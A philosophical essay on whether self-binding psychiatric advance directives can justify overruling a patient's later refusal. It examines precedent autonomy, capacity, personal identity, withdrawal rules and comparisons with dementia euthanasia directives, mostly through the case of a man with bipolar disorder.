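Most articles that criticise capacity assessments say they are unreliable. But even a perfect assessment of P might not show what the argument needs, because the argument's best-known defence uses a different threshold from the one these assessments test.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, distinguishes the ability to handle the information for a particular decision from a general ability to run one's life by a coherent set of values. In his view, the right to autonomy depends on the general ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, philosophers who give the earlier self authority over the later one usually accept that it has this authority only if the person has lost something more global than decision-making capacity.

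P might meet this stricter condition at the height of an episode. Dworkin thinks that a person has presumably lost the general ability if his choices systematically contradict one another, and perhaps also if they are "radically discontinuous with the values of his previous life". P gives away his possessions and loses his usual concern for his family and his own safety. But in the first week he can probably still run most of his life, so Dworkin's defence applies least well to P when his directive would be most useful.

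A supporter of self-binding can answer that the directive covers only admission and certain treatments, so it should be enough that P has lost capacity for those decisions. This seems right to me as a matter of proportion, but it means that the case for self-binding cannot use part of Dworkin's argument.

Most people with the disorder seem to accept that their refusals would lack capacity. Stephenson and colleagues report that 463 of 565 respondents in the UK survey (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, and 411 of those cited distorted thinking when unwell as a reason. Another 38 respondents believed they kept their capacity when unwell, and 26 of them did not endorse directives. So support for directives seems to depend partly on whether people think the third premise applies to them.

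### Why an earlier choice might outrank a later one

The fourth premise needs an account of why anyone should respect a person's choices. Dworkin considers two. On what he calls the evidentiary view, we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests best. This view weakly supports most advance directives, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced. It supports P's directive better, because he has repeatedly experienced the circumstances it covers.

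Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because we let people act against what they think is good for them, as many smokers do. He prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values, including by deciding what should happen after they lose capacity.

Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Suppose an accident leaves the man needing blood, and he pleads for it while he has capacity. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him because he has changed his mind. Now suppose the accident has also left him temporarily deranged, he asks for blood in this state, and he will be appalled when he recovers. Dworkin thinks the doctors would then violate his autonomy by giving it.

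Dworkin would still give blood to the man with capacity even if everyone knew that he would regret the transfusion tomorrow, so predicted regret does not explain the difference. He concludes that a past decision stands until the person changes his mind while still in charge of his life.

Like P, the deranged Witness will recover. But the Witness's document refuses blood, while P's requests detention. Someone could accept that an earlier refusal still holds after a loss of capacity and yet doubt that earlier consent can justify force. On the other hand, following the Witness's document may kill him, and following P's is meant to protect him. Many people will find it easier to detain P than to withhold blood from a man who is begging for it.

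If the fourth premise is true, it also applies to P's earlier refusals. Scholten and colleagues accept this in their 2019 paper on directives and the UN disability convention. They argue that if a patient had refused all psychiatric drugs in advance and asked for a respite house, staff would have strong reason to help him find one. Dutch law is less consistent. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, advance refusals of non-psychiatric care are binding there even if they may shorten life, but clinicians can set aside a psychiatric directive when the person meets the conditions for involuntary treatment. Precedent autonomy alone cannot justify a law that enforces P's consent to treatment but not his refusals.

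Consistency would probably have few drawbacks. Scholten and colleagues cite studies of 402 psychiatric advance directives from the United States, Britain and India, and none of the directives refused all psychiatric treatment.

### The interests of the person who is refusing

Dresser's main objection is to the fourth premise. She argued in 1986 that whoever decides for a patient can affect only the present and the future, so the decision should serve the patient as he is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that worries about ranking past wishes over present ones apply only to directives that bind people who still have capacity. Dresser's objection shows that this is too optimistic, because it concerns patients who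 have lost capacity.

In *Life's Dominion*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin replies that people have two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having good experiences, and they end when the person can no longer have them. Critical interests are in the things a person values, such as a sailor's interest in the preservation of his wooden boat. It makes sense to look after the boat for the sailor's sake even after he has died. Dworkin holds that what Margo valued likewise still counts among her interests after she has stopped caring about it.

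For P, the two approaches usually recommend the same thing. He will be well again in a month or so, and it is in his interest now to have a home and a family when he recovers. Someone who agreed with Dresser could therefore support his admission, but for his welfare and not because he had authorised it. The directive would then be only evidence of what is good for him, and a doctor who disagreed could set it aside.

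The approaches can lead to different conclusions if P asked for early admission mainly to spare his daughter. Dworkin could count her peace of mind among P's critical interests. On Dresser's approach, it would matter less, and P's distress at compulsory treatment, which he hates, would matter more.

Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) disputes a different part of Dworkin's case, the claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still value her family, even if she remembers too little to manage her own affairs. Jaworska holds that this woman's present values should guide her care and that others should help her act on them.

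This initially looks like a problem for self-binding, because P certainly seems to value things when he is manic. He preaches and has projects, and he cares about them intensely. If the ability to value is enough to give present interests authority, his refusal might prevail over the directive.

But Jaworska's patients typically keep some of the values they had before, while mania gives P new enthusiasms that conflict with his old values and disappear when he recovers. It is at least doubtful that these enthusiasms are values in her sense. Her account may even support the directive. If P still loves his children during an episode but cannot see what he is doing to them, helping him act on that value could mean taking him to hospital.

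The hardest case for this reply is someone who values some effects of mania both when ill and when well. The review found one article, based on service users' accounts, that counts losing the benefits of mania as a harm of self-binding. A refusal on those grounds may express a lasting value, but the directive might still take priority, since the person held the same value when signing and judged that other things mattered more.

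Seana Shiffrin goes further than Jaworska. According to the encyclopedia, she holds that autonomy is partly meant to let people control their experience through their own choices, and that anyone who can still choose has a claim to that control. Defenders of the earlier self reply that a choice which expresses one's values matters more than a mere preference. Even if they are right and P's directive outranks his refusal, the refusal still counts for something, because overruling it takes away some of his control over his experience. The staff should therefore use as little force as they can.

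### Whether it is the same person

The fourth premise is also true only if the person who signed and the person who refuses are the same person. Some philosophers hold that personal identity consists in psychological continuity, such as links of memory and character. If severe dementia breaks those links, Margo's directive is one person's order about another's treatment. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not.

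Directives can be defended in other ways, without this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who think that if a person turns into a being that is no longer a person, the earlier person has "something like a property right" over the successor. The proposal is controversial even for dementia, and it would not help with mania, because P is plainly still a person.

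Jeff McMahan raises a similar worry without claiming that the earlier person has ceased to exist. He argues that our special concern for our own past and future should weaken as our psychological connections to them weaken. A healthy woman would then have little such concern for herself in late dementia, and her earlier interests would carry less weight for the patient she becomes.

P and the people who know him say he is a "different person" when manic. Gergel and Owen do not take this literally. Even during an episode, he recognises himself as P and remembers his life, including earlier episodes. The change also reverses, so Gergel and Owen think the worry about permanent change has little bearing on his case. Anyone who claims that manic P is somebody else would have to say that the original P has stopped existing and come back about twenty times.

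The connections McMahan cares about are also much stronger in P's case than in dementia. P remembers the well man who signed the directive, and when he recovers he has to live with what he did. Bielby (2014), in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, agrees with the philosopher John Davis that cases of disrupted identity are probably rarer than the philosophical literature suggests.

A manic P might write his own directive telling doctors never to medicate him, even if he later asks them to. His lack of capacity when he wrote it disqualifies that directive. Recovery does not by itself show that P's wishes when well should prevail, since his mania also returns. Gergel and Owen draw on Davis's idea that the non-manic wishes dominate over time, but this cannot be the whole answer, because someone who was ill for eight months of the year would then be bound by the wishes they had while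 ill. The long periods in which P holds to his non-manic wishes make it more credible that they are settled, but do not give them their authority.

### Authenticity and the person's own story

*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) offers another reason to rank the earlier choice higher. As Bielby summarises the argument, autonomy can mean sovereignty (being able to decide for oneself) or authenticity (living by the deep concerns that make one who one is). A serious episode threatens authenticity most, and sovereignty depends on authenticity. A directive protects the concerns P needs to be sovereign at all, although it does not increase his sovereignty during the episode.

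This fits Gergel and Owen's advice that assessors compare P's reasons during an episode with how he has lived for years.

But other people may find it hard to tell which concerns are really his. The claim that directives promote decisions by the authentic self appears in 18 articles in the review, but only three include the objection that it may be unclear what that self is. People also change their deep concerns without being ill. If a man leaves his wife and joins a religious order, his family may say that he is not himself, and if authenticity were the only test, they might be allowed to stop him.

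Bielby says that Van Willigenburg and Delaere do not discuss the significance of competence, but thinks their account probably concerns people who have lost it. The account needs to be restricted to those people. Authenticity is more useful for deciding whether P has lost capacity, and for interpreting what he wrote, than as a separate ground for overruling him.

In *Advance directives in psychiatric care* (2001), Guy Widdershoven and Ron Berghmans give a narrative account of how a directive fits into the person's life as a whole. They treat it as part of a continuing story in which patient and doctor try to make sense of the recurring crises. Stephenson and colleagues list the paper as one of two that argue that a directive can support a person's continuity of identity by creating a narrative.

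On this view, the directive's authority comes more from years of discussion than from a signature. This helps with the objection that consent expires, because P and his psychiatrist would review the directive after each episode and revise it if it no longer fitted. But it also makes undue influence harder to rule out. A psychiatrist who helps tell the story of P's illness can also shape it, and P may come to describe his refusals as symptoms because his doctor always has.

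Gergel and Owen also favour writing the directive with a clinician, but they say their view of the self does not imply a strong notion of narrative. They have good reason to be cautious. David DeGrazia has suggested that a person has more reason to care about a later stage of life if he sees it as a true part of his story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes rational concern for oneself partly a matter of choice. P would still be the person the nurses held down, even if he decided that his manic episodes were no part of his story.

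### Will and preference under the UN convention

The UN disability committee would reject the fourth premise because it wants others to respect a person's decisions even in a crisis. Scholten and colleagues test this position on two invented patients.

Daniel has schizophrenia and refuses medication because he believes the psychiatrist wants to poison him. His directive says he does best on a low dose of olanzapine or quetiapine and does not want older drugs such as haloperidol. Debby has bipolar disorder, and her crisis plan says she wants no contact with her ex-husband during an episode. Now she insists on seeing him and threatens to leave the hospital if the staff keep him out. On the committee's view, Daniel goes without medication and Debby sees her ex-husband, just as if neither had written anything down.

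The objection that directives become useless in such cases is not decisive, because the committee could accept that loss in order to end forced treatment. Scholten and colleagues also argue from what it means to respect someone. German law distinguishes a person's "free will", formed while able to give valid consent, from the "natural will" that remains when that ability is gone. The psychiatrist George Szmukler reads the convention's phrase "will and preferences" in a similar way. If Daniel's will and his present preference conflict, following the preference means acting against his will.

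If a patient still lacks capacity after staff have tried to help him decide, someone else should make the choice he would make if he had capacity. The best evidence of that choice is an advance directive, followed by wishes he has expressed in conversation and then by his known values. The decision should rest on his medical interests only if none of this evidence is available. Scholten and colleagues think this ranking respects the person's own conception of a good life better than the committee's rule does.

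Some of the committee's supporters make concessions. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake would let a supporter act against someone's present preferences in an emergency if following them would amount to civil or criminal negligence. But they rule out forced treatment even then, so P would not be compulsorily admitted. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner come closer to precedent autonomy. They would let somebody who knows the person well act on the wishes that fit the person's identity once the person's abilities fall below a threshold. Scholten and colleagues say this is nearly their own model under another name, except that the supporter may be harder to hold to account.

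Their recommendations are milder than the ranking might suggest. They would give Daniel time to calm down, involve a peer supporter and try to persuade him later. They doubt the drug's likely benefit outweighs the harm of giving it by force, and would consider force only as a last resort. With Debby, they would try to have the visit postponed and, if that failed, might allow it with a trusted staff member present.

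Neither document is a self-binding directive, since Daniel named the drugs he prefers but did not agree to take them under restraint. P has explicitly agreed to compulsion, which strengthens the case for using it. But even for him, the four premises show only that others may overrule his refusal. Whether they should overrule it on a particular evening also depends on how much force that would take and what it would prevent.

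### Euthanasia on a written request in dementia

If a choice made with capacity always overrides a later one made without it, the principle also covers decisions about death. The Dutch euthanasia act lets a doctor rely on an earlier written request from a patient who can no longer express his will, provided the doctor meets the statutory criteria of due care.

The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed this for advanced dementia in April 2020. The case concerned a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose doctor had put a sedative in her coffee before ending her life. The Court held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request for euthanasia even if dementia has left the patient unable to confirm it. But the doctor must consider whether the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition differs from the one she foresaw in the request.

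A written request is not sufficient under either the act or the earlier rulings. Mevis and colleagues found that it was one factor among others, and that the patient also had to be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A contented patient like Margo would therefore probably not qualify, whatever she had signed. Dutch law on self-binding now also requires a further reason to act in the patient's present condition, because a judge must find serious harm as well as the circumstances described in the directive.

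Euthanasia directives and self-binding directives treat resistance differently. Mevis and colleagues conclude, cautiously because there were few rulings, that a doctor could not ignore later behaviour inconsistent with a request for euthanasia. Such behaviour could be enough to stop the procedure. In a self-binding directive, P predicts that he will refuse and asks the staff to go ahead regardless, so his refusal alone cannot be a reason to stop.

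The consequences of a mistake justify much of this difference. If the staff detain P wrongly, he loses some weeks of freedom and perhaps his trust in them, but he can later complain and rewrite the directive. After euthanasia, the patient can't object or tell anyone that the directive was a mistake.

Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the present patient's more vital interest in staying alive can outweigh an earlier person's serious interest in how her life story ends. P's present interest in his liberty is serious, but a few weeks on a ward do not threaten his survival, and his earlier choice may protect it.

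Someone who would detain P but would not end Margo's life therefore has to qualify the fourth premise. They could say that an earlier choice prevails unless acting on it would destroy an interest as vital as survival, or that it prevails only if the person will probably recover and be able to judge what others did. Dworkin would resist the second restriction, because he thinks the deranged Witness's refusal binds the doctors for reasons other than the Witness's later regret. But one can accept Dworkin's account of the source of that authority and still want a check on its use when the certifier may be wrong.

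Either restriction also affects self-binding directives. Some people with psychotic illnesses do not recover fully between episodes, so they may never be in as good a position as P to judge their treatment. And some treatments, like J.S.'s antipsychotic, can do lasting harm. Following a directive to give such a drug despite a later refusal needs a stronger justification than following one to keep the person in hospital for three weeks.

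## Overruling a refusal made with capacity, and the right to withdraw

P wants his doctors to act at the first signs of an episode, which is also when he is most likely to be able to decide for himself. They may therefore overrule him while he can still understand and weigh the decision. The argument from precedent autonomy does not cover this case, because one of its premises is that he lacks capacity. Not everyone with bipolar disorder loses capacity, according to *Why have I not been told about this?*, a survey of people with the disorder.

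American lawmakers have created the same difficulty. *Competency for Creation, Use, and Revocation of Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Srebnik and Kim, 2006) describes laws in Hawaii, Pennsylvania and Washington that let people choose what triggers their directive, such as spending a large sum in a short time. None of these laws specified what should happen if the trigger occurred while the person could still give or refuse informed consent. Srebnik and Kim find this more troubling than the opposite error, in which a directive goes unused because someone has lost capacity but shows none of the listed signs.

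### Whether a directive can be irrevocable

If P has capacity, remembers what he signed and still refuses, he seems to have done everything withdrawal could require. Srebnik and Kim write that "a person with decision-making capacity can always revoke an advance directive." English law is similar. In 2003 a High Court judge ruled that any condition making an advance directive irrevocable is "contrary to public policy and void". Bielby, in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, infers from this ruling that a directive designed to override a competent refusal would also be unlawful.

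Anyone who wants to overrule P in the first week therefore has to show that people may give up the power to withdraw, at least for a while. People do this all the time in business. According to *Binding Future Selves* (2014), an American law review article, contract law rarely releases people from agreements they regret, although courts have made exceptions on matters of great personal significance. Compulsory treatment is surely such a matter. The remedy also differs, because a singer who breaks a contract normally pays damages and is not forced to perform. Damages would be no use to P, who needs the staff to carry out the agreement on him, by force if necessary.

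Dresser objected to binding consent in her 1982 critique of the "voluntary commitment contract". Her objection is strongest when the person has capacity, because staff cannot then say that illness makes the refusal invalid.

### Davis's argument from autonomy over time

The best-known defence of overruling a competent refusal comes from the philosopher John Davis, who published it in 2008. It has five steps:

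1. Some people in an episode can still refuse treatment competently, and clinicians normally have a duty to respect their refusal.
2. The reason for this duty is respect for the person's autonomy.
3. The person will live with the consequences of what clinicians do, often for a long time.
4. Respecting autonomy therefore means letting people shape their circumstances as they wish over that time. It is not enough to give them what they want at this moment, or to stay loyal to what they once wanted.
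5. A directive lets someone with an episodic illness shape their circumstances in this way.

Davis concludes that clinicians can respect a patient's autonomy by enforcing a directive, even against a competent refusal.

Davis differs from Dworkin in the fourth step, where he does not give the earlier wish authority merely because it came first. He can accept Dresser's objection that a decision can affect only the present and the future, because he defends the directive on the basis of the life P will lead after the decision.

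One could doubt the second step by holding that a competent man's body is his own, so doctors may not inject him against his will, whatever he will think of it next month. On that view, the duty to respect a refusal does not depend on how well the refusal serves his plans, and the argument fails before the directive is considered.

Dworkin would give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who pleads for it with capacity, even if the man will later regret it. In general, as the philosopher Zak Kopeikin reads him, Dworkin lets a competent person's present autonomy override their earlier autonomy. Davis need not disagree about the Witness, since a man who dies without the transfusion has no later life to shape. But suppose the man would survive either way, and the transfusion would spare him a week of weakness but cause him years of shame. Davis's reasoning, unlike Dworkin's, then seems to favour withholding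 it.

### P's first week, and a change of mind for good reasons

Suppose P, in the first days of an episode, still has capacity and refuses admission. If the doctors leave him alone, he gets what he wants for a few weeks and then lives for much longer with an empty flat and a damaged relationship with his children. If they admit him, he is angry for perhaps a month and then has the life he asked for. On Davis's account, the doctors should admit him.

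Suppose the drug he took during his last admission left him with a tremor that stopped him playing the guitar. Over the summer, while well, he decided he would rather risk another episode at home than take it again. He never got round to changing the directive. In October he books a trip and talks faster than usual, the doctors come, and he refuses. If he will still hold this view next spring, then enforcing the directive defeats his attempt to shape his own life, and Davis's argument supports leaving him at home.

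Both answers seem right, but they depend on knowing which wish will last. In both cases the doctors see much the same thing, a fluent man who has signed a directive, shows some of the signs it describes and has an explanation for his refusal. Complaints about side effects may well come from a manic patient or from a man who has had them.

Letting clinicians overrule people who pass a capacity assessment also removes a safeguard against false alarms. In the invented example of the eight warning signs, the assessment ruled out about 50 of the 55 false alarms, because most well people pass it. Without that safeguard, clinicians need another way to tell a well person from one in the first week of mania. One can therefore accept Davis's reasoning in principle and still oppose a law that relies on it, because the argument works only when the certifier is right, and it applies at the stage when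 certifiers are least reliable.

A further objection is that P also shapes his future by withdrawing. If he cancels the directive with capacity, why should his signature count for more than the cancellation? Davis could answer that P will spend far more of his life wishing he had not cancelled. But if predicted regret justifies overruling him, it is not clear why the doctors need a directive at all, since they could predict the regret of many competent patients who never signed one. The directive has to matter as P's own authorisation, which again raises the question of whether he can withdraw it.

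Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, offers a test that relies less on forecasts. A person's directive binds her only to the extent that it expresses the values she still has better than what she says now. In his first week, P presumably still cares about his children and his home, so the directive passes. After the summer with the tremor, his refusal expresses his love of music better than the directive does, so the directive fails. Someone still has to judge what P values, but they can ask him that day.

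### Consent in advance and second thoughts

Tom Walker argued in 2012 that treating a patient under a Ulysses contract can, despite appearances, be treatment with consent, provided there are safeguards. If so, the staff do not need to justify overriding P's will, because he has agreed to what they are doing. This seems to require that P can agree in advance that, for a time, just saying no will not withdraw his consent. Bielby similarly describes this step as waiving one's right to full choice in a particular future situation, and prefers this to talk of a right held against one's later self, because only one person is involved, at different times.

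Washington's statute has gone some way in this direction. As Srebnik and Kim describe it, an incapacitated patient's earlier directive could count as voluntary consent even while the patient protested, but only if staff did not need physical force or restraint. Walker's argument has to go further, since it covers competent patients and P expects to resist.

Jennifer Radden's 1994 paper on second thoughts supports the other side. According to Kopeikin, she accepts that binding oneself is a central expression of autonomy, but thinks that changing one's mind is too. If she is right, a directive that rules out second thoughts protects one exercise of autonomy by blocking another, and its defender needs a reason to prefer the first. Radden acknowledges that second thoughts can have drawbacks, and Bielby cites her example of a patient who stays in hospital longer because staff followed the patient's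 changed wishes. Radden also observes that some people with episodic disorders count as competent on one understanding of competence and not on another, so whether P's refusal is competent may have no clear answer.

Gergel and Owen hold that only a loss of capacity can justify overriding a person's refusal. They use Davis's idea that the person's non-manic wishes dominate over time, but only to explain why those wishes should prevail once the person has lost capacity.

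They also warn against comparing mania with weakness of will. Writers on self-binding often mention savings accounts that penalise early withdrawals, or the philosopher Jon Elster's example of an academic who brings his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. The academic has conflicting desires at the same moment and can still talk himself out of drinking and flirting too much. Gergel and Owen think a manic person can no longer recall his ordinary priorities in a way that would restrain him. This is plausible at the height of an episode, but in the first week P may be more like the academic. If so, staff can still reason with him, which is a good argument for trying persuasion before force.

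Their position has a drawback for P. If the "some control" he expects to have is real and lasts until the third week, they would let him refuse until then, by which time he has let strangers into his flat.

### Sharing the decision with a trusted person

Bielby proposes a middle way for what he calls "competence-insensitive" arrangements, which apply even if the patient is clearly competent when refusing. The patient would share legal capacity with a trusted person, who would support the patient in making the arrangement and carrying it out. Bielby offers two legal models, which differ in how much support the trusted person gives.

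Bielby hopes that such an arrangement would constrain the patient's later choice without abolishing it. The English ruling against irrevocable directives would be less of an obstacle, because the patient could still revoke the directive. Suppose P could withdraw only if his brother agreed. In the week of the fast talking, his brother could say no. After the summer with the tremor, his brother would know about the guitar and could say yes. An assessor who met P for an hour would be less well placed to make that decision.

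The drawback is that the brother becomes a certifier, with a relative's usual biases, and his refusal would keep a competent man in hospital. A competent adult does not normally need a relative's permission to refuse a drug. P would have agreed to the sharing arrangement, so the difficulty about withdrawing consent applies to it as well, and P might want to cancel it in the first week too.

### Stopping a spiral into relapse

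Some defenders of self-binding directives think the early stage of an episode justifies overruling a competent refusal. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, divide episodic illness into remission, spiralling and relapse. During spiralling, symptoms suggest that a relapse is close, but prompt treatment may still prevent it. Many people in this state would pass a competence test. Standing and Lawlor think clinicians should nevertheless follow the person's earlier wish unless there is enough evidence that the person has genuinely changed their mind. They apply this to bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and addiction.

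They give four arguments, which they want readers to consider together. The first is that competence comes in degrees. P may pass the test in the first week and still be less competent than when he signed. Clinicians could compare the two levels, or require more competence than usual from someone who wants to go against a directive.

Competence comes in degrees, but it is less clear that a small difference in competence should determine which decision prevails. Most people are less competent late at night than in the morning, and nobody thinks that their morning decisions may be forced on them. A higher threshold would also conflict with English law, which applies one statutory test to everybody. Bielby points out that the law allows competent people to decide "for rational or irrational reasons or for no reason at all".

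The second argument is that clinicians should prefer whichever decision fits what the person finds most meaningful in life, such as close relationships or a good reputation. This comes close to Franklin-Hall's test.

The third compares P with a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If you cannot warn him, you may hold him back until you know whether he is aware of the damage. A soft paternalist, who intervenes only when a choice may not be informed or voluntary, then lets him cross if he still wants to. Standing and Lawlor argue that a directive works the same way, since doctors interfere only until the patient is stable. The patient can then cancel the directive.

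But the man on the bridge loses only a minute, and he can end the interference by showing that he knows the bridge is damaged. P already knows about mania from about twenty admissions, and nothing he says in the first week would end his detention. Holding him for longer is soft paternalism only if spiralling makes his refusal less than voluntary. Standing and Lawlor think it does. To show why a competence test might miss this, they imagine Ulysses tied to a mast with ropes that only a controller on shore can release. Although he is under the Sirens' spell, he passes the test by explaining lucidly that nobody has survived the rocks, that he accepts the risk, and that he can think of no better death.

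The example is persuasive partly because everyone in it knows about the spell. The controller knows where the island is and what the song does to people, but a psychiatrist listening to P in the first week has to infer the spell from P's behaviour.

Standing and Lawlor's fourth argument is that allowing harm can be as bad as doing it. They accept that doing harm is generally worse, but a father who lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers it. Doctors have a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who foresaw this situation and asked for help, so refusing the help may be a form of neglect. They concede that this argument alone wouldn't settle which of the two wrongs is worse, and they rely on the other considerations to decide.

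Their test for a genuine change of mind is the most practical part of the proposal. They imagine two versions of Jack, who has signed a contract. In one, he makes an appointment to cancel it and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he no longer needs it. They think only the first Jack has clearly changed his mind. They follow the philosopher Ryan Spellecy, who holds that a genuine change of mind requires a person to reconsider a plan rationally, because plans are more stable than desires. An investigator should therefore ask why the patient did not cancel the contract earlier.

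P's failure to withdraw his directive proves little about whether he still supports it if withdrawing is difficult. Many people put off paperwork. In the Netherlands, P would need a new statement of his capacity before he could withdraw, and he might just not have found an assessor.

Spellecy's own example, which Standing and Lawlor quote, raises a harder problem. Lucy is a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Her medication keeps her well, and after a long time without a relapse she decides that she no longer needs it. She then becomes distrustful, hears voices, disappears and lives on the streets until the police bring her to an emergency room. The contract would do most good if it took effect when she stopped the medication. But she is then still in remission, and her decision, though mistaken, is probably competent. The only evidence that she was already spiralling would be that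 she had stopped, and if that were enough, any decision to stop would count as a symptom, even one made for good reasons.

Standing and Lawlor propose several safeguards. People could write a contract only after a certain number of relapses, and only for treatment that has worked for them before. The contract would have a time limit and need frequent review and the approval of a medical and legal body. They also adopt Dresser's idea that the patient should list circumstances in which staff must disregard the document. P could write, for example, that staff may lock the door but not hold him down for an injection. This would help whatever view one takes of his refusal, because it lets him decide in advance how much force staff may use to carry out his plan.

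### Compulsory care on request in borderline personality disorder

In Stockholm, some patients with borderline personality disorder have asked emergency doctors for immediate compulsory care. The disorder involves rapid changes of emotion and, often, self-harm. A typical patient tells the doctor that she will come into hospital only under compulsion, because she does not trust herself to resist suicidal impulses if she is free to leave. Lundahl and colleagues regard this as a form of Ulysses contract. Most psychiatrists in their two earlier studies recognised the practice, although the Swedish Mental Health Act does not support it and nobody knows how common it is.

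Patients with this disorder generally have capacity, both when they ask for detention and later when they want to leave. Staff who hold such a patient to her request will therefore probably be overruling a competent refusal. Lundahl and colleagues accept compulsory care for people who lack capacity and benefit from it. They argue that it should be ruled out if either the lack of capacity or the benefit is in doubt, even if the patient agreed in advance, and they reject five arguments for making an exception here.

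One argument for overriding the refusal is that brain processes determine what these patients do, so they have no free will to override. Lundahl and colleagues reply that, if this were true, it would be equally true of healthy people. Another argument is that the patient chose the paternalism herself. Lundahl and colleagues reply that the staff must still impose it on her after she has changed her mind, and that the staff are medically and legally responsible for what they do.

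Some clinicians argue instead that a patient in crisis lacks capacity. Lundahl and colleagues point out that strong emotion and dangerous impulses do not prove this. The law presumes capacity, a marginal reduction does not displace the presumption, and assessors should not infer incapacity from the likely consequences of a decision. Standing and Lawlor suggest nearly the opposite, that clinicians should demand more competence from someone with a contract. Srebnik and Kim take a position in between. They would have assessors consider incapacity when a choice's risks far outweigh its benefits, but find it only if the patient fails in specific decision-making abilities.

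The fourth argument is that the contract expresses the patient's authentic self. Lundahl and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell which of two conflicting desires is more authentic, and see no reason to think a desire is less authentic because it is destructive. They suspect that people call the safer desire authentic because they prefer its results. The same objection applies to Franklin-Hall's test and to Standing and Lawlor's appeal to meaningful concerns. It is less serious for P, who has lived by the same concerns between episodes for many years, than for a patient whose wishes change within an evening.

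The last, practical argument is that if the doctor sends the patient away and she kills herself, the authorities will ask why nobody detained her. Lundahl and colleagues reply that detention may not be the safe option. According to British guidelines, taking over responsibility can weaken a patient's ability to look after herself, and detaining her when she threatens self-harm may teach her to use such threats again. Lundahl and colleagues also cite a study in which patients who had used crisis services were at greater risk of later suicide.

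The last finding is weak evidence of harm, because people who are more seriously ill probably use crisis services more. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not examine compulsory care for these patients, and that the harms they describe may not follow from a single night's detention. The evidence better supports the claim that nobody has shown a benefit than the claim that detention does harm. The first claim is enough for their conclusion, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to detain her.

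They take no position on other diagnoses, though they say self-chosen paternalism may be acceptable in mania, where episodes remove capacity. Their objection about benefit is also weaker in P's case, because he knows from experience that treatment shortens his episodes. But their objection about uncertain capacity applies almost unchanged to his first week.

### Rules on withdrawal and the return of the certifier

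Lawmakers have to decide when P's "no" cancels his directive. The American rules in this table are as Srebnik and Kim reported them in 2006, when 21 states had laws specifically on psychiatric advance directives.

| When the person may withdraw | Where it applies, or who proposes it | What someone has to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | Michigan and Kentucky | Only that the person has said so |
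| Only with capacity | Most American states with such laws; Gergel and Owen's model | Whether the person has capacity now |
| Unless incompetent or spiralling | Standing and Lawlor | Also whether an episode is beginning |
| Only with a certificate | The Netherlands | The person's capacity, in an independent statement |
| As the person chose when signing | Arizona and Washington | Depends on the choice |

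The first rule needs no certifier, but it makes self-binding impossible because P could cancel his directive while manic. His doctors could still use the document as evidence of what he wants when well, as Srebnik and Kim note, but they would need other grounds to detain him.

If P can withdraw the directive only while he has capacity, someone has to decide whether he has it when he refuses. In many American states, the same finding of incapacity activates a directive and prevents its withdrawal. This rule is simple, but one mistaken finding both sends a competent person to hospital and stops them from cancelling the directive. If the directive takes effect earlier, at a point P chose, he can cancel it immediately if he still has capacity, so early activation lets staff do little more than remind him of what he wrote.

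Standing and Lawlor's rule requires a second judgment. The signs of spiralling would be largely the same as the signs that trigger the contract, so anyone who showed them would trigger the contract and lose the right to withdraw at the same moment. A person who showed them for innocent reasons could not withdraw until somebody accepted that the reasons were innocent.

A certificate moves the assessment to the time when P wants to withdraw. If he is well, the assessment is easy and the main drawback is inconvenience. If he is in the first week of an episode, the assessment is as difficult as before, and P has to arrange the appointment.

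The two rules differ in who bears the risk when capacity is in doubt. Suppose 100 people with directives refuse treatment after their warning signs have appeared, and half of them have capacity. Assessors judge 60 correctly and cannot decide about the other 40, of whom 20 have capacity. If a refusal counts unless somebody proves incapacity, 20 people who lack capacity go without the treatment they asked for. If the directive stands unless somebody proves capacity, staff overrule 20 people who have capacity. Better assessments would reduce both numbers, but no rule can bring both to zero.

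A waiting period could avoid some of these assessments. For example, P could be allowed to withdraw at any time without a certificate, but the withdrawal would take effect six weeks later. A cancellation in the first week of an episode would then come too late to stop his admission. If he changed his mind while well, the old directive would stay in force for those six weeks. He has had about twenty admissions since early adulthood, or fewer than one a year, so the chance of an episode starting in that time is probably below one in ten. But if one did start, the staff could still overrule him even if he had capacity. Gergel and Owen would presumably reject the arrangement for that reason.

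### What people who write directives want

People who have made directives disagree about whether they should be able to cancel them. Srebnik and Kim report that 57% of the 106 people who wrote psychiatric advance directives in their study did not want to be able to revoke them while their capacity was impaired. In a group of this size, a majority that narrow could be due to chance. Srebnik and Kim recommend that states let each person choose, as Arizona and Washington did, because a single rule might deter people who want the other kind of directive from making one, or push them into a kind they do not want.

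None of the same people revoked a whole directive over 487 crises. In 105 crises (22%), someone changed their mind about a particular instruction, most often about whether to go to hospital or use an alternative. Srebnik and Kim take this as a sign that worries about revocation may be exaggerated. That seems reasonable for directives that mainly state preferences about care. This finding is less reassuring for P, because the most important instruction in his directive is hospital admission, the kind people most often changed their minds about.

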